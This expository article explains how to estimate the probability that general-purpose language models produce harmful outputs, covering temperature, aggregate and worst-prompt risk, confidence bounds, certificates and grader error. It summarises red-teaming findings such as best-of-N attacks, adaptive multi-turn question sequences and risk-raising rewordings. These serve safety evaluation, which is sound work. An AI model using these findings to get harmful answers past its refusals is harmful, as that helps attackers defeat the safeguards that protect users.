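# Estimating the Probability of Harmful Outputs from General-Purpose Language Models

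## What is being estimated

A general-purpose language model is a program that takes in any text and produces text in reply. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI by its ability to perform a variety of tasks rather than specialise in one function or domain. The same model may draft a contract, correct a computer program and answer a question about chemistry. It could also produce harmful answers, such as working instructions for a weapon or a fabricated news story. Developers therefore train their models to refuse requests for such answers, and the models usually do. But a model picks its words partly by chance, so one that refuses a request 999 times may answer it on the thousandth try.

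A developer about to release a model would like to know how likely it is to produce a harmful output. That probability has no definite value until someone specifies which prompts the model will receive, how it samples its answers, who or what judges whether an answer is harmful, and how many times people will use the model.

### From prompt to label

A prompt (or query, in some papers) is the model's input, including any earlier turns of the conversation. The prompt distribution describes how often each possible prompt occurs in the use under study. A homework helper and a tool for security researchers can run on the same model but have very different prompt distributions, and so very different rates of harmful output.

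The model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the text before it.

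A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The software divides every score by the temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities, so the probability of a token with score s is proportional to exp(s/T). Suppose only two openings are possible, and at T = 1 a refusal has a probability of 99% and a compliant opening 1%. The odds in favor of refusal are then 99 to 1. At T = 2 they shrink to the square root of 99, about 10 to 1, and the compliant opening comes up 9% of the time. At T = 0.5 they grow to 99 squared, or 9,801 to 1. At T = 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

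The first few tokens matter a lot because all later tokens depend on them. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that under greedy decoding, 87 of the 91 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, gave on a set of harmful requests began with the same few words. At temperature 2, 43% of the samples on refused prompts diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those still refused in other words, so diverging from the greedy opening often doesn't lead to a harmful answer.

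A higher temperature does not always mean more harm. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small models 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts off the random draws). Responses were labelled as refusals, partial answers or full compliance, and between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, changed label at least once. Full compliance was least common at the highest temperature, 1.0, perhaps because the text was less coherent. In practice, a temperature of 0 removes most of the randomness but not all of it. Between 5% and 12% of prompts still changed label from one seed to another, which Larsen attributes to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistent labelling.

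For this reason, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) includes the settings in its definition of the system under test. These include the temperature, the maximum length of the answer and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction a company places before every conversation. If one of these changes, the old estimate may no longer apply, even though the model is the same.

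A grader then decides whether the answer counts as harmful. The grader may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) or a second language model with written instructions. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same outputs to eight automated graders. Of 520 answers from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one classifier found 1.9% harmful and another 7.7%. The harmful share also depends on the cut-off. For a grader that scored answers from 1 to 5, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as harmful and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

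Some of that spread is grader error, but some of it comes from different definitions of harm. Wan and colleagues found that some graders count any answer that fails to refuse, while others count only answers that could plausibly hurt someone. Either might be sensible to measure, but they are different quantities, so a probability reported without naming the grader and the cut-off is hard to compare with any other.

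### Four quantities and a worked example

The prompt-level risk of a prompt x is the probability that one sampled answer to x is harmful, with the model, its settings and the grader held fixed.

p(x) = P(grader labels the answer harmful, given prompt x)

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this the elicitation probability, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) calls it query risk. A single answer is either harmful or harmless, but a prompt's risk can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Two prompts that the model refused in testing may differ in risk by a factor of a thousand.

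Prompt-level risk is specific to the exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and adding no trickery. For one request about spreading xenophobia, their estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 model was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the riskiest rewrite. Counting harmful answers in their 10,000 reference samples could check the higher estimate, but the lower one is too small to check this way. When they sampled directly from the riskiest rewrites, harmful outputs appeared sooner. A low estimate for one wording therefore gives little assurance about other wordings of the same request.

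Jones and colleagues define three ways to summarise a deployed model's risk across n prompts, where pᵢ is the probability that a single answer to prompt i is harmful. Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one output is harmful when the model answers each prompt once. If the answers are independent, this equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Worst-prompt risk is the largest pᵢ. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts for which pᵢ exceeds a chosen threshold τ.

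Here is an invented set of five prompts with prompt-level risks of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2.

| Quantity | Formula | Value for the five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level risk | pᵢ | 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% |
| Aggregate risk | 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) | 1 − 0.9999 × 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 24.8% |
| Worst-prompt risk | max pᵢ | 20% |
| Behaviour frequency, τ = 0.1 | share of prompts with pᵢ > τ | 1 of 5 = 20% |

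The last two values are both 20% by coincidence. Lowering τ to 0.02 doubles the behaviour frequency to 40% but doesn't change the worst-prompt risk. Removing the fifth prompt lowers the aggregate risk from 24.8% to 6.1%. In real sets of prompts, too, much of the risk tends to come from the upper end of the distribution, which is why Jones and colleagues focus on it.

The choice among these measures depends on the harm. Aggregate risk is the natural measure when a single failure could be catastrophic. Behaviour frequency suits a failure that matters mainly when a prompt triggers it routinely, but it can miss a lot of risk. A large enough set of prompts can have a high aggregate risk even when each prompt's risk is far below the threshold, which makes the behaviour frequency zero.

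The average risk also depends on the prompt distribution. If the five prompts are equally common, the average is 5.2%. If the first makes up 96% of use and the others 1% each, the average is 0.27%, about 19 times lower, even though the model and grader are the same.

### What scale does

If every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the expected number of harmful outputs after a million prompts is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1. The probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, which is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

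The expected number of harmful outputs and the probability of at least one are different quantities that are easy to confuse. If batches of a million prompts produce an average of one harmful output each, about 37% of batches would contain none, another 37% exactly one, 18% two, and 8% three or more. The expected number and the probability of at least one are nearly equal when both are small, but they diverge as the expected number grows, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

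| Prompts at a risk of one in a million | Expected harmful outputs | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If the risks of a million prompts add up to one, the probability of at least one harmful output is lowest, at about 63%, when the risks are equal. It is higher when the risks differ, and reaches 100% when one prompt has all the risk.

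Tests fall near the top of this table, and deployed models fall far below the bottom. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of prompts, and deployed models at billions of prompts a day. If the probability of a harmful output is one in a million per prompt, a test of 1,000 prompts would find nothing 999 times out of 1,000, but a model receiving a billion prompts a day would produce about 1,000 harmful outputs daily.

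Repeating a single prompt also raises the chance of a harmful answer. If each answer has probability p of being harmful, sending the prompt K times produces at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a 1% risk per answer becomes 98% over 392 tries. They then criticize a published comparison of two methods of attacking a model, in which one method scored 89% and the other 31%. The experimenters had sampled 392 answers to each request for the first method and judged the most harmful-looking one, but had judged only a single answer for the second. The two percentages estimate different things, so the gap between them does not establish that the first method is better.

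### When the answers are not independent

The product in the formula for aggregate risk assumes that answers are independent, given the prompts and their risks. This is nearly true for separate conversations with an unchanging model, because the software makes fresh random draws for each answer.

The independence assumption fails inside a conversation, because the model's answer becomes part of the next prompt and one harmful reply may make another more likely. It also fails under greedy decoding, where the same prompt gets the same or nearly the same answer every time. Repeating a prompt a thousand times then adds almost no risk beyond the first try, so new risk comes only from new prompts.

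Failures are more troublesome when many of them share a cause. For example, a wording that gets past the model's refusals can spread on a forum, and thousands of people can paste it in the same afternoon. The company can also change the risk of every conversation at once by editing its system prompt.

A service might handle a million prompts a day, with no risk on 99 days out of 100 and a risk of one in 10,000 per prompt on the remaining day, when such a wording circulates. Over the hundred days it would produce about 100 harmful outputs, an average of one a day, as in the calculation above. But they would all occur on the same day, so the probability of at least one on a day picked at random would be 1% instead of 63%. Someone who watched the service for a month would probably see none. Dependence can therefore change the aggregate risk greatly without changing the expected number of harmful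 outputs.

### Why a narrow system is easier

By contrast, a program that reads handwritten digits on bank cheques always takes an image of a digit and returns one of ten labels. It can make only ninety kinds of mistake, since each of the ten digits can be mistaken for nine others. A tester can collect cheques from the bank that will use the program, count each kind of mistake and assign it a cost. Smudged ink or a new style of handwriting may later raise the error rate, but neither can add a new kind of mistake.

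No such list exists for a language model. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, point out that both its inputs and its outputs are open-ended, and that whole areas of competence can stay unknown until a prompt happens to elicit them. Their example is AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers had adapted GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, for fantasy role-play. With the right inputs, players got it to discuss any topic. Although the game looked like a narrow product, the model behind it still had its full range of abilities, including harmful ones.

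This openness makes the probability harder to estimate in three ways. First, nobody can list all the prompts in advance, so testers have to partly guess the distribution they sample from. Second, Bengio and colleagues describe new capabilities as sometimes emerging unpredictably, and these can let a model fulfil requests well that its predecessor lacked the ability to fulfil. Third, some users write jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. They rewrite these prompts whenever they fail, so the prompt distribution shifts in response to the defences being tested.

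## Counting harmful outputs by direct sampling

The simplest way to estimate the probability p of a harmful output is to sample many answers and count the harmful ones. If a tester draws n answers and the grader labels k of them harmful, the estimate of p is k/n. This method, called direct sampling or naive Monte Carlo, needs no access to the model's internals, so anyone who can send prompts can use it.

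If the tester sends one prompt n times, k/n estimates that prompt's risk. The same fraction estimates the average risk over the prompt distribution if the tester instead draws a new prompt from the distribution each time and samples one answer to it.

### How many answers it takes

If the trials are independent, k/n equals the true probability p on average, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing the standard deviation by p gives the relative error, which is the typical difference between k/n and p as a fraction of p.

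relative error = √((1 − p)/(np))

When p is small, the relative standard error is close to 1/√(np). Since np is the expected number of harmful outputs, the precision depends on how many the tester finds, and a relative error of 10% requires about 100 harmful outputs.

| True probability p | Answers needed for 50% relative error | Answers needed for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 400 | about 10,000 |
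| 1 in 10,000 | about 40,000 | about 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 4 million | about 100 million |

The grader has to label all of these answers too, so a hundred million samples means a hundred million judgements for one number.

With far fewer samples, the estimate is almost never close to the true probability. If one answer in a million is harmful, a test of 1,000 answers will almost always find none, and the estimate will be zero. If the test does find one, the estimate will be at least 0.001, which is at least a thousand times too high. These errors cancel out only when the estimates are averaged over many tests.

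### Exact intervals and the rule of three

A tester should therefore report a range as well as an estimate. The textbook range is the estimate plus or minus two standard deviations, but it is misleading when k is zero. The estimated standard deviation is then also zero, so the range shrinks to the single point p = 0, as if the test had proved that the model never produces harmful outputs.

The exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 avoids this problem. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to a single fixed prompt. For 95% confidence, the lower limit is the value of p at which k or more harmful outputs would occur with a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer would occur with a probability of 2.5%. In symbols, the two limits solve these equations, where C(n, i)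 is the number of ways to choose i answers out of n:

Σ C(n, i) pᵢₒwⁱ (1 − pᵢₒw)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summing i from k to n

Σ C(n, i) pₕᵢgₕⁱ (1 − pₕᵢgₕ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summing i from 0 to k

When k is zero, the lower limit is simply zero. Here are some intervals for a test of 3,000 answers.

| Harmful outputs in 3,000 answers | Estimate k/n | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.12% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0008% to 0.19% |
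| 3 | 0.10% | 0.02% to 0.29% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.16% to 0.61% |

The 95% describes the procedure. If many testers ran the same test and each computed an interval, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true p. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of lying inside one particular interval. That claim would require assuming how likely different values of p were before the test. The tester also has to choose n in advance, because the 95% guarantee no longer holds if they keep sampling until the interval looks good.

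Tests of well-trained models often find no harmful outputs at all. The tester then only needs an upper limit and can put the whole 5% chance of error on that side. If the risk is p, the probability of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. Zero harmful outputs in 3,000 trials puts the rate below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. (The table has 0.12% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% on each side, which gives about 3.7/n.)

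At a billion prompts a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean a million harmful outputs daily. Lowering the upper limit on the rate to one in a million requires three million harmless answers in a row. A model whose true rate is one in a million would pass that test only 5% of the time. A model would need a true rate of around one in ten million to pass about three times out of four.

Nazeri and colleagues' main complaint is that the lower limit stays at zero until a harmful output appears, so until then the test can't establish that there is any risk. In their example, one prompt produced no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, and the limits jumped as harmful answers appeared.

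One proposed alternative to direct sampling is to use the model's token probabilities, which give the exact probability of any particular answer. Adding up the probabilities of different harmful answers gives a minimum value for p, the probability of a harmful output, however the tester found those answers. This minimum has no sampling error, but calculating it requires access to the token probabilities, and it doesn't provide an upper limit on p.

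### One answer against ten thousand

Many safety tests take only one answer per prompt, often the greedy one. Angell and colleagues measured how much this can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without jailbreaks, to five small open models trained to refuse such requests. For each request they generated one greedy answer and 10,000 answers at a temperature of 1. A small language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

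| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Each figure in the last column is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer, not the share of answers that were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, but for any of those requests, it may have been the only one in 10,000. A user who asks once would usually get a refusal, while a user who can resend a request thousands of times has a much better chance of getting a harmful answer.

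Grader errors could also account for some of the increase. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never produced one. The table is therefore stronger evidence that one greedy answer is a poor test than that the true share for Llama-3.1-8B is close to 74%.

Sampling more answers also changed the ranking of the models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request. This can happen because the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in K tries is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K over the requests, where pᵢ is the probability that a single answer to request i is harmful. This average depends on how the risk is spread across the requests.

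Suppose model A has a 50% chance of giving a harmful answer to one request in ten and no chance on the others, while model B has a 0.1% chance on every request. With one answer per request, A gives a harmful answer to 5% of requests and B to 0.1%. With 10,000 answers per request, A gives at least one harmful answer to 10% of requests and B to nearly all of them. Which model is safer therefore depends on how many times people repeat their requests.

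*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also reports that greedy testing underestimates risk, and that the gap grows with model capability. In the stronger and more safety-tuned models it covers, most of the risk came from prompts whose greedy answer was harmless. The five models above fit this pattern only loosely. The increase was about sixtyfold for Olmo-3-7B, which had the fewest harmful greedy answers, and sixfold for Llama-3.2-1B, which had the most. But Llama-3.2-1B's rate could not have risen much further, since it reached nearly 100%.

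Even with 10,000 answers per request, and more than three million per model, the experiment could not measure small risks precisely. If none of a request's answers were harmful, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03%, so the risk could be one in 5,000 or one in a billion. If ten were harmful, the estimated risk is 0.1%, but the exact interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

### Twenty-five wordings of one request

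Those measurements apply to 313 exact wordings. Angell and colleagues collected 25 rewrites of each request, and rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated Phi-4's risk at about five in a trillion with the original wording and 0.15% with the riskiest rewrite. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate rose from zero to 14%.

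Direct sampling would have taken too much computation to produce these estimates. There were 7,725 rewrites, so sampling 10,000 answers to each would have required about 77 million answers per model. The experimenters instead used importance sampling, drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. They then checked the result by direct sampling on 100 of the requests, with 100 answers to each wording.

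| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Requests with a harmful answer, riskiest rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

This check matters because the highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be an overestimate. Drawing new answers from the unaltered model removes that bias, and the increase was still large. However, comparing one original wording with the worst of 25 rewrites measures how much the risk varies between wordings. A typical rewrite may be no riskier than the original.

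Because risk varies between prompts, a tester who can sample only a limited number of answers has to choose between sampling more prompts and sampling more answers per prompt. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a risk of 50% and the others have none, so the average risk is 0.5%. If the tester draws 10,000 prompts at random and samples one answer to each, the estimate has a relative error of about 14%, the same as if every prompt had a risk of 0.5%.

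Taking 100 answers to each of 100 prompts works much worse. There is a 37% chance that none of the prompts is risky, in which case the tester finds no harmful outputs in 10,000 answers. Applying the rule of three to those answers would give an upper limit of 0.03%, about one-seventeenth of the true average. This limit is wrong because the rule assumes 10,000 independent draws from the prompt distribution, and the tester made only 100.

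Repeating prompts is still necessary for measuring worst-prompt risk or behaviour frequency, because both depend on the risks of individual prompts. For the average risk, new prompts are usually the better use of the budget.

### How the vast prompt space hurts

There are far too many possible prompts to test them all. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at about 10^10,000 for a model that accepts about 2,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives the same figure, since 100,000^2,000 = 10^10,000. Many current models accept much longer prompts.

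The number of possible prompts does not by itself prevent an accurate estimate of the average risk, because it does not appear in the formula for the relative error or in the equations for the exact interval. Opinion polls work for the same reason, since a random sample of 1,000 people is about as precise for a large country as for a small one. If a tester could draw prompts independently from the true distribution, 3,000 harmless answers would put the average risk below 0.1% whether there were a million possible prompts or 10^10,000.

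Nobody knows the true distribution of prompts before release. The test prompts could represent 99.9% of future use perfectly and still miss the other 0.1% because it is of a kind the testers didn't think of.

average risk = 0.999 × (risk on tested kinds) + 0.001 × (risk on the untested kind)

If an untested kind of prompt makes up 0.1% of all prompts, and the risk is 1% on that kind and one in a million on the tested kinds, the average risk is about 11 in a million, eleven times what the test measures. Sampling more of the same test prompts only makes the estimate for the tested kinds more precise. For very rare harms, a small gap in the test prompts can therefore matter more than sampling error.

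The experiments above don't solve this problem. Angell and colleagues used small ready-made sets of prompts, chosen partly because harmful answers had to be common enough to check by direct sampling. They suggest that future work model the prompts people send in practice. A company that already runs a similar model can approximate these prompts with past conversations, though those come from users of the older model.

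The distribution of prompts also changes after release, as users, companies and attackers find new uses for the model. A 95% interval computed from last month's prompts doesn't account for changes in the distribution since then.

Both problems are worse when a few prompts account for most of the risk. In the earlier example, where one prompt in 100 has a risk of 50%, the average risk doubles if those prompts grow from 1% of use to 2%. The other prompts could stay the same, so someone looking at ordinary traffic might not notice the change.

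The size of the prompt space matters more directly for claims about the worst case. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random and could learn the exact risk of each. If none were high-risk, then high-risk prompts would probably make up less than 0.1% of use. Random sampling still couldn't rule them out, because with so many possible prompts, even that small share could include an enormous number of them.

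### Certificates for a chosen prompt distribution

Some researchers avoid the unknown distribution of prompts by specifying their own. They define a random procedure for generating prompts, sample from it, and compute an exact confidence interval for the model's failure rate. They call the result a certificate. *Lumos* (2025) gives the example of a claim that a system's response is safe with probability at least 0.99 over a distribution of prompts meant to elicit harm.

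Chaudhary and colleagues argue for certificates because there are so many possible prompts that some will always draw a biased answer, which makes it impossible to guarantee that the model never fails. A probability can still be informative. They also argue that a score on a fixed list of prompts comes with no guarantee for any other prompt, whereas a certificate covers every prompt the procedure could generate, including those nobody sampled. However, the guarantee applies to the average over those prompts, not to each prompt separately.

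Their own certificates concern social bias. They took sets of prompts that differed only in the demographic group mentioned, such as men or women, and put the same random text before each prompt in a set. A program then compared the model's answers within the set and labelled them biased or unbiased. Each certificate used 50 samples and a 95% interval.

For Mistral-7B, on 250 sets of prompts about professions, the average interval for the probability of unbiased answers was 92% to 100% when the added text was random tokens and 22% to 42% when it was a mixture of known jailbreaks. Both results are valid, so a certificate means little unless readers know how the prompts were generated.

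Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, extend the method to whole conversations. For each of 68 harmful goals, they generated 100 related but less harmful questions and linked those with similar meanings. They drew random sequences of questions in several ways, such as picking questions at random and sometimes adding a jailbreak, or following the links adaptively, favouring questions closer to the goal after the model answered and further from it after a refusal. A conversation counted as a failure if GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged that any answer achieved the goal.

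Each interval again used 50 samples. These are the median limits across the 40 cybercrime goals, for three models that newer versions have since replaced.

| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreaks | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8% to 20.5% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1% to 93.5% | 54.3% to 81.3% |

Changing the procedure raised the interval for Claude Sonnet 4 and lowered it for DeepSeek-R1, so no single procedure was the harshest test for every model.

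Nova Premier's 0% to 7.1% is exactly the interval for zero failures in 50 conversations. Because that range includes both 5% and one in a billion, 50 conversations are too few to show that failures are rare, although they can reveal a model that fails often. Showing a failure rate below 1% with the same two-sided interval would take about 370 conversations without a failure.

The 95% guarantee also applies to each certificate separately. Six models, 68 goals and four ways of drawing conversations make 1,632 intervals. Even if the method works as intended, up to about 80 of them could be expected to miss the true value, and the guarantee can't be used to tell which ones.

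A certificate can also cover how often prompts are risky instead of the average risk. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a program that bounds a model's risk on each prompt without random sampling, then uses a threshold to label the prompt risky or not. The share of risky prompts in a random sample gives an exact confidence interval for their share in the whole distribution. In a privacy test that paired requests with adversarial system prompts, at least 42% of the system prompts in the distribution were risky for each of five models, at 95% confidence.

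None of these intervals estimates harm in ordinary use. The researchers built most of their distributions to provoke failures, so real users might see far fewer failures, while a skilled attacker might cause far more. Chaudhary and colleagues say their certificates are local, each covering one region of the prompt space, and measure average behaviour within that region. An average failure rate of 1% could mean that every prompt fails 1% of the time, or that one prompt in 100 always fails.

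The interval is also calculated as if the grader's labels were all correct. The grading program that Chaudhary and colleagues used for the prompts about professions agreed with human judgements of bias in 76% of cases. The exact interval accounts for random variation in drawing the 50 samples, but not for the 24% of cases in which the program and humans disagreed.

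## When the grader makes mistakes

Graders miss some harmful answers and flag some harmless ones as harmful. A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers it flags. When harmful answers are rare, false flags can far outnumber correct ones even if the false-positive rate is tiny.

### How graders label harm

The grader that takes the least compute is a keyword check, which searches an answer for stock refusal phrases and counts it as harmful if it finds none, even if the answer is rambling or off-topic. *PandaGuard* (2025) compared such a check with three language models acting as graders. The keyword check reported much higher rates of harm and agreed with the models only slightly more often than chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.07 and 0.13.

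Many tests instead ask a language model to score answers against written criteria, then apply a cut-off. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) tests how well leading commercial models withstand jailbreaks. Its grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 on how fully it complies, how relevant it is to the request, and how many of the expected harmful details it contains. An answer counts as harmful only if the first two scores both reach 0.75 and the third reaches 0.5. The third cut-off is lower because the lists of details are long, and an answer can be harmful without containing everything on them.

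Researchers check these graders against labels from human reviewers, but the reviewers also need a definition of harm. Timm and colleagues told their reviewers to count an answer as harmful only if it gave specific, actionable guidance. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of four automated graders, reviewers used a five-point scale and counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful, even if the instructions would not work. A vague, hedged answer could therefore count as harmful in the second study but not in the first.

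Lowering a grader's cut-off catches more harmful answers but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose that 1% of answers are harmful. With a low cut-off, a grader might have a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and so flag 2.9% of all answers. With a high cut-off, the same grader might have a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and so flag 0.7%. As estimates of the true 1% rate, both figures are wrong, and the first is about four times the second.

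### Correcting for known error rates

A tester who knows both error rates can correct the estimate. Let p be the true share of harmful answers, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The observed share of flagged answers is q = sp + f(1 − p), where the first term comes from harmful answers and the second from harmless ones.

q = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

Solving for p gives the correction.

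p = (q − f)/(s − f) = (observed rate − false-positive rate)/(sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models used as graders. It gives 1% for both of the cut-offs above.

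The formula requires s to be larger than f. If they are close, the denominator is small and magnifies any error in the numerator, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also notes. Testers have to estimate s and f by comparing the grader's labels with human labels on a calibration set.

### Why the correction fails for rare harms

Suppose 10 of 1,000,000 outputs are harmful, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On average, it flags 9 of the 10 harmful outputs and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of the flagged outputs are harmful. The table shows results for the same grader when harm is more common.

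| Harmful outputs per million | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 900 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The number of false flags hardly changes, because nearly all outputs are harmless in every row but the first. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem at Pinterest, where they estimate how often users see posts that break the rules. They tune their grader mainly to avoid false positives, because these can multiply the estimate many times over, while missed posts can lower it only by the share missed.

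With exact inputs, the correction gives the right answer in the last row, since (0.00100899 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001) is 10 in a million. But the number of flags varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about √1,009, or 32, more than three times the 9 correct flags. The corrected estimate therefore has a standard deviation of about 35 harmful outputs when the true number is 10, and it would be negative about 39% of the time.

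A larger sample reduces this noise, but slowly. Even if the tester knew f exactly, they would need about 50 million outputs to get a relative error of 50%, compared with 400,000 with a perfect grader.

Uncertainty about the false-positive rate, f, causes even larger errors. If the tester believes f is 0.09% when it is really 0.1%, the correction gives about 121 harmful outputs instead of 10. If they believe it is 0.11%, the correction gives about −101. Both Lee et al. and Dobi et al. give a formula for the variance of the corrected estimate that includes this uncertainty.

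Var(p) ≈ [Var(q) + (1 − p)² Var(f) + p² Var(s)]/(s − f)²

Here each variance is that of the tester's estimate. When p is tiny, the factor p² nearly eliminates the effect of uncertainty in s, but (1 − p)² barely reduces the effect of uncertainty in f. The tester therefore needs human labels on many harmless answers. With 100,000 labels, the typical error in f is about 10%, which was enough to ruin the estimate above. Reducing that error to 9 flags per million harmless answers would take about 12 million labels, more than the number of outputs in the test.

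Low sensitivity matters more when the grader flags nothing. For 3,000 answers without a flag, the rule of three puts the rate of flags below 0.1%, but the upper limit on the rate of harm is 0.1% divided by the sensitivity. This limit is 0.11% if the sensitivity is 90% and 0.5% if it is 20%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI agents that handle transactions. Its grader caught only about a fifth of the types of defect, and on one dataset it flagged nothing. If the tester doesn't know the sensitivity, zero flags give very little information about the true rate.

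### False successes under repeated attempts

Many jailbreak tests count an attack as successful if the grader flags any of K answers to a request, so the chance of a false success grows with K. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, the chance that it flags at least one of 1,000 harmless answers is 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) includes a human check of such a test, in which a small Qwen model produced 4 million answers to repeated, slightly altered requests. Only 14% of the answers flagged by one grader, Granite, were harmful, compared with 79% for the classifier from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. When both graders flagged an answer, it was harmful 88% of the time. But the HarmBench classifier caught only 30% of the harmful answers that at least one grader flagged, while Granite caught 85%.

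The errors were worst on the 20 requests that were hardest to break. People reviewed 97 answers to these requests that only Granite had flagged, and found 2 of them harmful. Most of the apparent successes on these requests were Granite's false positives.

False flags can also change which attack looks strongest. *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers best-of-N, an attack that sends many altered copies of a request and keeps the answer that looks most harmful. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate at first, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that were real. This adjustment is rough because it ignores harmful answers the grader missed and the possibility that a request drew several flagged answers. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

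### How often graders agree with people

Graders can do well on answers to requests sent without an attack. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the grader Qwen3Guard agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 95 of 100 such answers to StrongREJECT requests.

But high agreement does not guarantee an accurate rate. *Reading Scene States* (2026) tests attacks on models that take images as well as text. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of three reviewers on 46 of 50 answers, but it put the success rate at 72%, compared with the reviewers' 80%. All four disagreements must have been harmful answers that the grader missed, so they did not cancel out.

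Agreement is also easy to achieve when most answers are harmless. In the example with 10 harmful outputs in a million, a program that labelled everything harmless would be right 99.999% of the time. A less extreme case comes from *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), where two automated graders agreed on 90% of 400 answers. One flagged 62 and the other 49, but they flagged only 36 of the same answers.

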